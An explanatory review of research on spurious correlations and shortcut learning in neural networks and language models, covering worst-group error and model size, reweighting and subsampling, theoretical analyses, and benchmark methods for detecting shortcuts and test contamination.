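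The new arithmetic problems come closest to testing this. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned to do better than the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training, so training did more than make its existing good answers more frequent. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B didn't manage this with the same rewards. But the problems were new only in how they combined addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, which Qwen could already do reliably one step at a time.

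Reinforcement learning in particular requires a model that already succeeds sometimes. Wang and colleagues tried training on each of 14 problems alone. The model almost never earned a reward on two of them, one because its official answer was wrong and the other because it was too hard. Training on these two raised accuracy by 18 and 9 points, less than rewarding correct formatting did. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, more than 99.9% of its groups of eight attempts contain no correct solution, and the model learns nothing about the problem from those groups. Fine-tuning on worked solutions doesn't require the model to succeed first, but the model would then have to learn the ability itself from the examples, and a few hundred may be far too few.

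## Do larger models rely more on spurious patterns?

Relying on a spurious feature, such as the blue water behind a ship, can have serious consequences. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) cites a medical example in which networks trained to detect a collapsed lung had learned to look for the chest drain used to treat it. As a result, they did poorly on patients who had not yet been treated.

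Making a network larger can increase its reliance on spurious patterns, but the clearest evidence for this comes from networks trained with extra weight on rare cases. With ordinary training, small networks also rely on these patterns, and larger pretrained networks often do better on the rare cases.

### Waterbirds and blond celebrities

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) used two image tasks that have since become standard. In Waterbirds, the network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The images show birds cut from one set of photographs and pasted onto backgrounds from another. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of landbirds in front of land. In CelebA, the network has to decide whether a celebrity is blond. Most of the blond people are women, so gender is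 a spurious feature.

Each task has four groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature. The worst-group error is the highest error among the four, usually the error on waterbirds on land or blond men. These groups each make up about 1% of the training images, so a network can misclassify most of the images in them and still have a low average error.

A common remedy is to give rare groups more weight in training. The reweighted objective divides the loss on each example by its group's share of the training set. Blond men make up about 0.85% of CelebA, so each of their photographs gets a weight of about 118, while a photograph from a group that made up half the data would get a weight of 2.

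For CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNets of increasing width. For Waterbirds, they trained a simple classifier on 1 to 10,000 random combinations of features from a pretrained ResNet-18. The table gives the worst-group error on test images, in per cent.

| Training | Model size | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted | Best small model | 25.6 | 26.6 |
| Reweighted | Large enough to fit every training image | over 60 | 42.4 at best |
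| Ordinary | Any size | over 50 | about 44 |

As the reweighted models grew, their average error fell but their worst-group error rose. The best small model on CelebA, which was also the smallest, misclassified 12.4% of its worst group even in the training set. The large models classified every blond man in the training set correctly but misclassified most new ones, so they had memorised those photographs without learning to recognise blond hair on men.

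In the last row, ordinary training gave a poor worst-group error at every size, so keeping the network small was not enough to prevent it. Small networks did better only with reweighting, and making them larger removed most or all of that improvement.

### Counting the exceptions

To find out why, Sagawa and colleagues built an artificial dataset with 3,000 examples. Each example has a label and a spurious attribute, each either +1 or −1, which agree in 90% of examples. It also has 100 core features, each equal to the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 10, and 100 spurious features, each equal to the attribute plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.

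A model could predict the label from the average of the spurious features. This average almost always reveals the attribute, so the rule fails only on the 10% of examples where the attribute and label disagree. The model could instead use the average of the core features, but the noise in that average has a standard deviation of 10/√100 = 1, which gives the average the wrong sign 15.9% of the time. With either rule, a large model can fit every training example by memorising the ones the rule gets wrong. The table shows how many there are for each rule.

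| Training set | Exceptions to the spurious rule | Exceptions to the core rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 examples, attribute and label agree in 90% | 300 | 476 |
| 3,000 examples, attribute and label agree in 50% | 1,500 | 476 |

A model biased towards memorising as little as possible will learn the spurious rule in the first case and the core rule in the second. The experiments followed the same pattern. With 90% agreement, the worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for very large ones. With 50% agreement, large models did better than all the small ones. Size also stopped being harmful when the researchers made the spurious features uninformative or noisy enough.

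The count is only an illustration. A model that used only the spurious rule would get nearly every new example in the rare groups wrong, so the large models' 55% error suggests that they combined the two rules.

The formal argument is about the size of the weights. It uses a linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and a very large number of pure noise features. As in benign overfitting, the model can use the noise features to fit each exception without affecting its other predictions, but every exception adds to the sum of squared weights. Among solutions that use only the spurious feature, the smallest sum is at most

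a + b × (number of examples in the rare groups)

while for solutions that use only the core feature, it is at least

c × (number of all examples)

where a, b and c are constants for a given level of noise. If the rare groups are small enough, the minimum-norm solution relies on the spurious feature. Sagawa and colleagues proved that its worst-group error is then at least two thirds, compared with less than a quarter for a reweighted model without the noise features. Their theorem requires at least 100 rare examples and at least 2,000 common ones for each of them, or over 200,000 examples in total, so it doesn't directly describe small datasets.

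The same analysis explains why reweighting fails. Once a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, training without regularisation moves it towards the boundary with the widest margin, whatever weights the examples have. Strong weight decay prevents a perfect fit, and it lowered the worst-group error of large reweighted models but raised their average error. On CelebA, a small model still had the lowest worst-group error.

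### Removing examples instead of reweighting them

If the problem is that the core rule has too many exceptions, removing common examples should help. A balanced subset of the artificial dataset has 600 examples, 150 from each of the four groups. The core rule has only about 95 exceptions in this subset, while the spurious rule still has 300.

Sagawa and colleagues tried this on the image tasks by discarding examples at random until all four groups were the same size as the smallest. This left only 3.4% of the CelebA training set and 4.6% of Waterbirds. Larger networks now had lower worst-group and average errors. On CelebA, a large network trained on the subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small reweighted network trained on the full set. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. But a large network with ordinary training had an average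 error of 4.6%, so improving predictions for blond men made predictions worse on average.

This remedy is hard to use on a small dataset. If only five of 500 examples belong to the rarest group, the balanced subset has 20 examples. The remedy also requires someone to identify the spurious feature and record it for every training example.

Balancing the classes is easier because it requires only the labels. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) compared ways of balancing classes when fine-tuning pretrained models. Showing the smaller class more often, or giving it more weight, helped at first on CelebA and on a collection of online comments, but as training continued, the worst-group error rose until it was no better than without balancing. They suspect that the models overfitted the rare examples they saw again and again. Stopping training early,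 at the right point, seemed to prevent the rise.

Removing examples from the larger class worked better on CelebA but harmed results on Waterbirds. The rare blond men in CelebA belong to the smaller class, so none of them were removed. In Waterbirds, the rare landbirds in front of water belong to the larger class, and cutting that class to less than a third of its size removed most of them. A compromise, removing some of the larger class and showing the smaller class more often, gave the best results on Waterbirds and the comments.

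### Why ordinary training uses spurious features

Most people train without reweighting, often because they don't know which spurious features their data contain. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, worked out exactly how much a linear model trained this way relies on a spurious feature. In effect, they take a picture of a boat on blue water, replace the boat with an unrelated object, and check whether the model still tends to predict "boat", which would mean it is using the water.

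With more examples than features and no regularisation, linear regression doesn't rely on the spurious feature on average. A ridge penalty changes this. Suppose the outcome equals a core feature x, and a spurious feature y has a correlation of 0.9 with x. Both have variance 1. With unlimited data, ridge regression gives them these weights:

| Ridge penalty | Weight on x | Weight on y |
|---|---|---|
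| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The penalty applies to the squares of the weights, so dividing weight between two similar features incurs a smaller penalty than giving it all to one. A very strong penalty shrinks both weights towards zero.

With limited, noisy data, some penalty usually improves predictions. Bombari and Mondelli proved that when there are many more examples than features, the penalty that minimizes test loss is in the range where a stronger penalty still increases reliance on the spurious feature. Tuning the penalty on ordinary validation data therefore produces a model that uses the spurious feature. By the usual standard this isn't a mistake, because the feature improves predictions on new data from the same collection.

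This is consistent with the finding that strong weight decay helped large reweighted networks, because reweighting removes the correlation between the spurious feature and the label. If the correlation in the example above were zero, y would get no weight, whatever the penalty.

Their analysis also defines "simple" in the common claim that networks prefer simple features. A spurious feature is simple if most of its variance lies in a few directions, as with a background that is blue all over. When they spread the variance of the backgrounds more evenly across directions in CIFAR-10 pictures of boats and trucks, the model relied less on the backgrounds, but its ordinary test loss rose. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found a similar effect in networks. With ordinary training, worst-group error was above 90% in several cases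 and was especially high when the spurious feature was as simple as a watermark.

To study size, Bombari and Mondelli analysed a network with one very wide hidden layer, which keeps its random starting weights while training adjusts only the output layer. Its predictions are nearly the same as those of linear regression with a ridge penalty of

r × D/n + s × λD/p

where D is the number of inputs, n the number of examples, p the number of trained parameters and λ the penalty that the user chose. The constants r and s depend on the type of unit. Even if λ is zero, the first term remains, much as the weak directions in benign overfitting act like a ridge penalty. This explains why a large network can rely on spurious features without any explicit regularisation.

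The first term doesn't depend on p. In this model, a network already much larger than its dataset doesn't rely more on spurious features as it grows further. Halving the number of examples, however, doubles the first term, which can increase that reliance.

### Patterns that a network learns first

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) uses the neural tangent kernel to study the order in which a network learns patterns. The kernel's eigenvalues determine how quickly a very wide network learns each pattern. For a linear network trained on clustered data, the paper proves that patterns associated with larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster. If most waterbirds appear in front of water, for example, the network learns about the water first.

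Training for longer doesn't necessarily correct this. In the simplest case, the centres of the clusters lie in perpendicular directions, all at a distance of 1 from the origin. The network's final weight on the direction of a cluster with a share π of the data is then

π/(v + π)

where v is the average variance within the clusters. Take one cluster with 95% of the data and another with 5%. If v is 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.83, so both directions count. If v is 0.5, they are 0.66 and 0.09, and the larger cluster dominates. A dataset whose examples are widely scattered therefore leaves a lasting preference for the common pattern.

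The result also suggests that memorising as little as possible is not the only cause of the problem. Sagawa and colleagues' proof depends on training that maximises the margin. Lim and colleagues added a penalty on large outputs, which stops the network from widening its margin indefinitely, but the preference for the common pattern remained.

In one experiment with a pretrained ResNet-18, the labels suggested by the spurious features on Waterbirds and CelebA matched the quickly learned patterns better than the true labels did. However, those labels had been chosen by looking at the network's predictions on test images, which makes the agreement less surprising.

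Training settings can also affect how much a model relies on spurious patterns. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that larger learning rates reduced reliance on spurious features in a range of networks and datasets. Comparing large and small models can therefore mislead if they were not equally well tuned.

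### Why pretraining can help

Pham and colleagues varied the depth and width of several image networks and of the language model BERT, and found no case in which a larger network clearly had a higher worst-group error under ordinary training. Networks trained from scratch did not get better or worse with size. Among pretrained networks, the larger ones did better on Waterbirds, where ResNet-152 had a worst-group error about 18% lower than ResNet-18, and on MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their size made little difference on CelebA.

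Larger models may simply make fewer mistakes of every kind. *AGRO* (2022) reports that bigger and better pretrained models improved average and worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, but that the gap between the two did not change. LaBonte and colleagues found that larger pretrained models generally had lower worst-group error, but only with a suitable method of balancing the classes.

*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) investigated where the benefit of pretraining comes from. In the MultiNLI dataset, a sentence made up of words from another sentence usually follows from it. The HANS test contains sentence pairs for which this rule fails. For example, "The judge who met the lawyer left" does not imply that the lawyer left. PAWS is a similar test for models trained on QQP to recognise questions with the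 same meaning. Its pairs share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, not pretrained | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-Base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-Large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

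Pretraining and size both helped a great deal on HANS. The MultiNLI training set has 393,000 pairs, and only 727 of them are clear counterexamples to the word-overlap rule. Tu and colleagues removed these and then other pairs that came close to breaking the rule. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training set, most of the pretrained models did little better than guessing on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random had no such effect. Pretraining allowed the models to learn from a small number of counterexamples that the rule was unreliable, but did not teach them this on its own.

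This fits the idea of counting exceptions. If pretraining makes the core features clearer, so that the core rule fails on 5% of the 3,000 artificial examples instead of 15.9%, the core rule has 150 exceptions, fewer than the spurious rule's 300. But the pretrained features have to suit the task. Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds classifiers also used pretrained features, and the large ones still did badly on the rare groups.

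PAWS shows that a few counterexamples aren't always enough. QQP has 247 of the relevant kind, but the sentences in PAWS are longer than those in HANS and the differences between them are subtler. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each test, accuracy quickly reached 100% on HANS but rose only slowly to around 90% on PAWS. A small dataset may have hardly any counterexamples. At MultiNLI's rate, a dataset of 500 examples would have about one.

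Learning from counterexamples also takes time. BERT-Base stopped improving on MultiNLI after about three epochs but kept improving on HANS until about the tenth. Stopping training when average validation accuracy levels off may therefore be too early for the rare cases. But longer training doesn't always help. LaBonte and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy on rare cases when they repeated or upweighted examples from the smaller class.

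### Evidence from newer models

The largest recent comparison, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), found no simple relationship between model size and reliance on spurious patterns. It tested 194 models that match images with descriptions, ranging from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. The models were not trained on the test tasks, so any spurious patterns they relied on came from the web data used in pretraining.

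Besides CelebA, they used UrbanCars, where the task is to tell city cars from country vehicles such as pickups. Its two spurious features, the background and a nearby object (such as a traffic light or a cow), may suggest the wrong answer. The table uses worst-group accuracy, which is 100% minus the worst-group error.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
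|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Rank correlation with amount of pretraining data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change from a larger model with the same data and design (points) | +2.6 | −0.6 | −4.2 |

On CelebA, larger models had no advantage over smaller ones when the models differed only in size. Size did correlate with better results overall, but larger models also tend to have more or better training data, which may explain the correlation.

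Results on UrbanCars varied too much for the average drop to be good evidence that size does harm. The larger model did better in 12 comparisons and the smaller in 13. In one series of three models, worst-group accuracy went from 82.4% to 34.4% to 50.4% as size increased. Size was linked to accuracy most strongly when the background and object both matched the vehicle (a correlation of 0.52) and most weakly when both were misleading (0.16). Larger models therefore seem to make better use of context, which helps only when the context matches the vehicle.

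Reliance on spurious patterns tracked the amount and quality of pretraining data more consistently than it tracked model size. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% accuracy on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to the filtering alone, but the two sets of models also differed in design.

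*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer benefit from size in language models. The researchers asked ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for each river's length. The models' choices often contradicted their own figures, although following those figures would have given more correct answers. Their choices depended partly on which river came first in the question, which was more famous, and which had a name more closely associated with words like "long".

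For the smallest models, these three cues predicted the choice better than the models' own figures. The largest models relied more on their figures, especially when the figures were accurate. Better knowledge doesn't explain the difference, since two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters gave more accurate figures than some much larger ones but made worse choices. The order of the names still affected every model's choices. Asking the models to reason step by step made those of every size use their figures more, and narrowed the gap between large and small models.

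## How can one tell whether a model has learned the task or the quirks of its dataset?

The best evidence comes from examples where a model that learned the task would answer differently from one that learned the quirk. A test set from the same source as the training data contains few such examples, so researchers create them. Recent language models often answer correctly when relying on a quirk would give the wrong answer, but they still rely on quirks when a dataset contains them.

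### Why a held-out test set is not enough

Suppose that 95% of the ships in a collection of photographs are on water and 95% of the other objects are not. A network that only detects water gets 95% right on both the training and test sets, so it has no generalisation gap. A network that recognises ships but gets one photograph in twenty wrong has the same scores. One can tell the two apart by testing them on just the exceptions, such as ships in dry dock and aeroplanes over the sea. The first network gets all of these wrong, while the second still gets 95% right.

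A lower score on a new test has at least three possible causes. The model may have learned a shortcut that fails on the new test. Its training data may have included the old test's questions (contamination), making its old score too high. Or the new test may be harder.

These causes affect scores in different ways. A shortcut lowers the score mainly on examples where it gives the wrong answer. Contamination makes the score on old questions higher than the score on new ones of equal difficulty. A harder test also lowers the scores of people and of models that could not have seen the old questions.

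### Hiding part of the input

If a model can do a task without information the task requires, the answers must be available some other way. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tested for this in language inference, the task in MultiNLI. They trained a simple classifier on only the second sentence of each pair, the hypothesis, and withheld the first, the premise. It got 53.9% right on MultiNLI and 67.0% on SNLI, a similar dataset with photo captions as premises. Always giving the most common answer would get about 35%.

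The clues came from how people wrote the hypotheses. Paid workers read a premise and made up one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was false. Many used a word such as "nobody" or "never" in the false sentence, and they often added a purpose to the one that might be true, as in "to catch a stick", a phrase from the example in their instructions.

The best full model in the study got 93.4% right on the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had solved, but 72.7% on the rest. This suggests that the full model used the same clues as the classifier, although the second group may be harder for other reasons too. Removing the easy examples doesn't solve the problem, because if one removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign that a hypothesis is *not* a contradiction.

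*Adversarial NLI* (2019) instead asked people to write hypotheses that fooled strong models. In the last two of its three rounds, a model that saw only the hypothesis got about 42% right, and a model that saw both sentences got about 43%. The test had fewer clues, but it was so hard that it could hardly distinguish the two models. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that having language models write the data doesn't remove the clues either.

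Those results are old, but the clues still affect current models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all the nouns from the sentences and measured how much of its advantage over guessing each of eight language models kept. With three possible answers, for example, a model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 73% keeps about 70% of its advantage. The seven models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% on MultiNLI, but only 14% to 29% on *Adversarial NLI*. Size made little difference on MultiNLI, where OLMo 3 kept 68% with 7 billion parameters and 70% with 32 billion. The eighth model, Grok 4.7, reasoned before answering and kept about 40% on both.

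MultiNLI is old and widely copied, so the models might have memorised it. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis collected sentences from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write new hypotheses for them. Some hypotheses imitated MultiNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known clues. The table gives the range across the models.

| New examples | Accuracy on full sentences | Advantage kept without nouns | Advantage kept with only nouns and verbs |
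|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI style | 98–100% | 50–75% | 42–59% |
| Without the known clues | 93–98% | 37–57% | 62–74% |

The models could not have memorised these examples, yet with the nouns removed, they did better when the clues were present. Keeping only nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not" and "never", reversed this advantage. The first column shows that the models could also do the task without the clues, so a model that uses a shortcut may not need it. However, the new set is small, and a single volunteer checked most of the examples.

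A model can also succeed with partial input because it has already learned the answers. On yes-no questions about biomedical research, models kept 64% to 89% of their advantage without the evidence they were supposed to use. A classifier given only the questions did no better than always choosing the more common answer, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis think the models had mostly learned the answers beforehand.

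### Cases where the shortcut fails

A more direct test is to write examples on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs that tests for reliance on word overlap and on two narrower versions of the same shortcut. The shortcuts give the wrong answer for half of the pairs.

Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, got nearly every HANS pair right when the shortcut worked. When it failed, they mostly got less than 10% right, although guessing would get 50%. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI itself, but it got no HANS pairs right when the two sentences differed only in who did what to whom.

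HANS is harder than MultiNLI, but this can't explain the pattern. People recruited online got 76% right on HANS, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study, but did equally well whether the shortcut worked or not. The models' training data is a better explanation. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MultiNLI training pairs that supported the word-overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradicted it. (Tu and colleagues, who counted differently, found 727 counterexamples.)

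BERT did very well on HANS after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar pairs to its training set, an increase of about 8%. It may partly have learned the sentence patterns that HANS uses. When the researchers left some patterns out of the added pairs, BERT did well on some of the missing ones but got others completely wrong.

Larger models have since done better on HANS without added examples. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) reports scores after ordinary training of 61.2% for GPT-2 Medium and 70.8% for GPT-2 Large. T5, another language model, improved only from 77.8% in its Large version to 78.9% in a version with 3 billion parameters. A model that always follows the shortcut gets 50%, so even if the larger T5 made no mistakes where the shortcut works, it still got about 42% of the other pairs wrong.

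*JustLogic* (2025) allows a similar check on a newer model. The model reads a paragraph and decides whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. Only the true and false statements have their content in the paragraph, so checking for matching words can help a model guess which statements are uncertain. GPT-5.5 answered 88.8% of all questions correctly, and 83.2% of those where this clue misleads. The older GPT-4o fell further, from 65.6% to 55.1%.

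Tests of this kind can only detect shortcuts that someone has thought of. A good score on HANS shows that a model doesn't depend on word overlap, but the model may depend on another shortcut.

### Writing new problems of the same kind

One can test for contamination by writing new questions that match the old ones as closely as possible. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models.

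The worst-affected models scored about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Scores fell for nearly all versions of Phi and Mistral, whatever their size, but the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of a drop. Its developers probably didn't keep the test out of the training data for this model alone, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that Mistral Large had learned to solve such problems whether or not it had seen the test.

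GSM1k's creators also checked that it wasn't harder than GSM8K. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems. When shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, people picked out the GSM1k problem 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Two language models trained only on data from before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both sets.

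Contamination explains only part of the drop. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of the GSM8K test tended to drop more, but there were clear exceptions. The Llemma models, for example, had a few of the test problems in their training data and hardly dropped. Developers can also fit a model to a test indirectly, by collecting similar training problems or by keeping whichever version scores best. A drop also doesn't mean that a model has only memorized answers, since Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

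Zhang and colleagues expected that by mid-2025 school arithmetic would be too easy to distinguish new models. But contamination also affects harder tests. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, could complete more than half of the MATH500 problems word for word.

### Changing the names and numbers

Varying existing problems takes less work than writing new ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. In a further test, they added an irrelevant clause to problems. For example, in a problem about how many kiwis Oliver picked over three days, the clause was that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five from the total.

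These are some of the scores, in per cent, for models released in 2023 and 2024:

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that these models matched patterns from their training data and did not reason. The second column of scores is weak evidence for this, because a score of 87% on 100 problems has a margin of error of nearly 7 points in either direction, about as large as most of the drops.

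Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models with a method that accounts for differences in difficulty between templates. Only eight models' scores changed significantly. The new versions also contained larger numbers, which made the arithmetic harder, and accounting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. Another model, Phi-2, no longer scored lower when it could write a program to do the calculation. Patterns learned from the training data were the best explanation they found for only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B.

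Their objection doesn't cover the irrelevant clauses, which they didn't test and which caused much larger drops. These drops look more like the result of a shortcut than of contamination. In most school problems every number matters, so using all of them is a rule that usually works. The stronger models followed it less often, but even o1-preview lost 15 points compared with the versions without the extra clause. Neither study tested models from 2025 or 2026, so these scores don't show how current models would do.

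### Training the same model again

Researchers can look for an unknown quirk by training several copies of a model that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples. If the copies score the same on ordinary test data but differently on unusual data, the training data did not determine which rule they learned. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification in 2020 and found it in several kinds of models, including medical imaging and language models.

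*UNMASK* (2026) describes a method for finding shortcuts and training models to avoid them. Three copies of BERT trained with this method averaged 83.7% accuracy on MultiNLI and varied by only 0.3 points. On the HANS pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer, they averaged 54.3% and varied by 18.9 points. MultiNLI scores would therefore have been little help in choosing the copy that handled those pairs best.

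Three copies are too few to measure the variation precisely, and it isn't always so large. When Korakakis and colleagues trained five copies of BERT in the ordinary way, accuracy varied by 0.3 points on MultiNLI and 1.3 points on a test from outside the training distribution. But averaging over a whole test can hide the variation. In the *UNMASK* experiment, accuracy on HANS as a whole varied by only 4.1 points.

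Agreement between copies doesn't prove that they learned the task, because they may all have learned the same shortcut. The method is also impractical for the largest models, which are too expensive to pretrain several times for a comparison. These experiments don't show whether larger models vary less.

### Misleading details in photographs

Models that answer questions about images learn from so much web data that nobody can list all the spurious features in it. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore looked for such features through a model's mistakes. They gave GPT-4o about 56,000 multiple-choice questions and collected the 11,225 it got wrong. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out the questions where a misleading detail seemed to have caused the error, such as an umbrella that suggests rain in a sunny scene.

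To check each suspected detail, they generated ten images with it and ten without. They kept a question if at least one of three models did at least 30 percentage points better without the detail. This left 124 questions about real images, each with ten generated images that contain the same detail.

All 15 models tested did worse on the real images than random guessing, which would get 40.7%. The best scored 37.9%, while GPT-4o scored 15.3% and OpenAI's later o3 scored 29.0%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models got 64% to 85% right. Size had no consistent effect. Llama 3.2 scored 37.9% with 11 billion parameters and 31.5% with 90 billion, while Qwen 2.5 scored 33.9% with 7 billion and 37.9% with 32 billion.

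These scores understate the models' ability because the set includes only questions that GPT-4o got wrong. GPT-4o's low score is therefore largely a result of the selection, and other models probably find many of the same questions hard. The check with generated images is also imperfect, because a model with a 50% chance of being right on every image will still pass the 30-point test by luck about 13% of the time. The selection has less effect on scores for the generated images, where the best model, o4-mini, got 51.5% right.

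Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on some of the traps and tested them on others. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Fine-tuned on | Llama 3.2 11B, unseen traps | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen 2.5 7B, unseen traps | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 79.8 |
| Generated images with traps | 80.0 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 67.2 |
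| Both | 71.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 74.5 |

Training on varied traps helped the models avoid new kinds of trap but made them worse at ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to pay more attention to the whole scene, and that they had previously answered some ordinary questions using shortcuts. The models may instead have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which would help on a set made up entirely of traps and hurt on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. A prompt that warned GPT-4o about misleading details and asked it to describe them before answering raised its score on the real images from 16.1% to 41.9%, and lowered its score on ordinary questions by only about two points.
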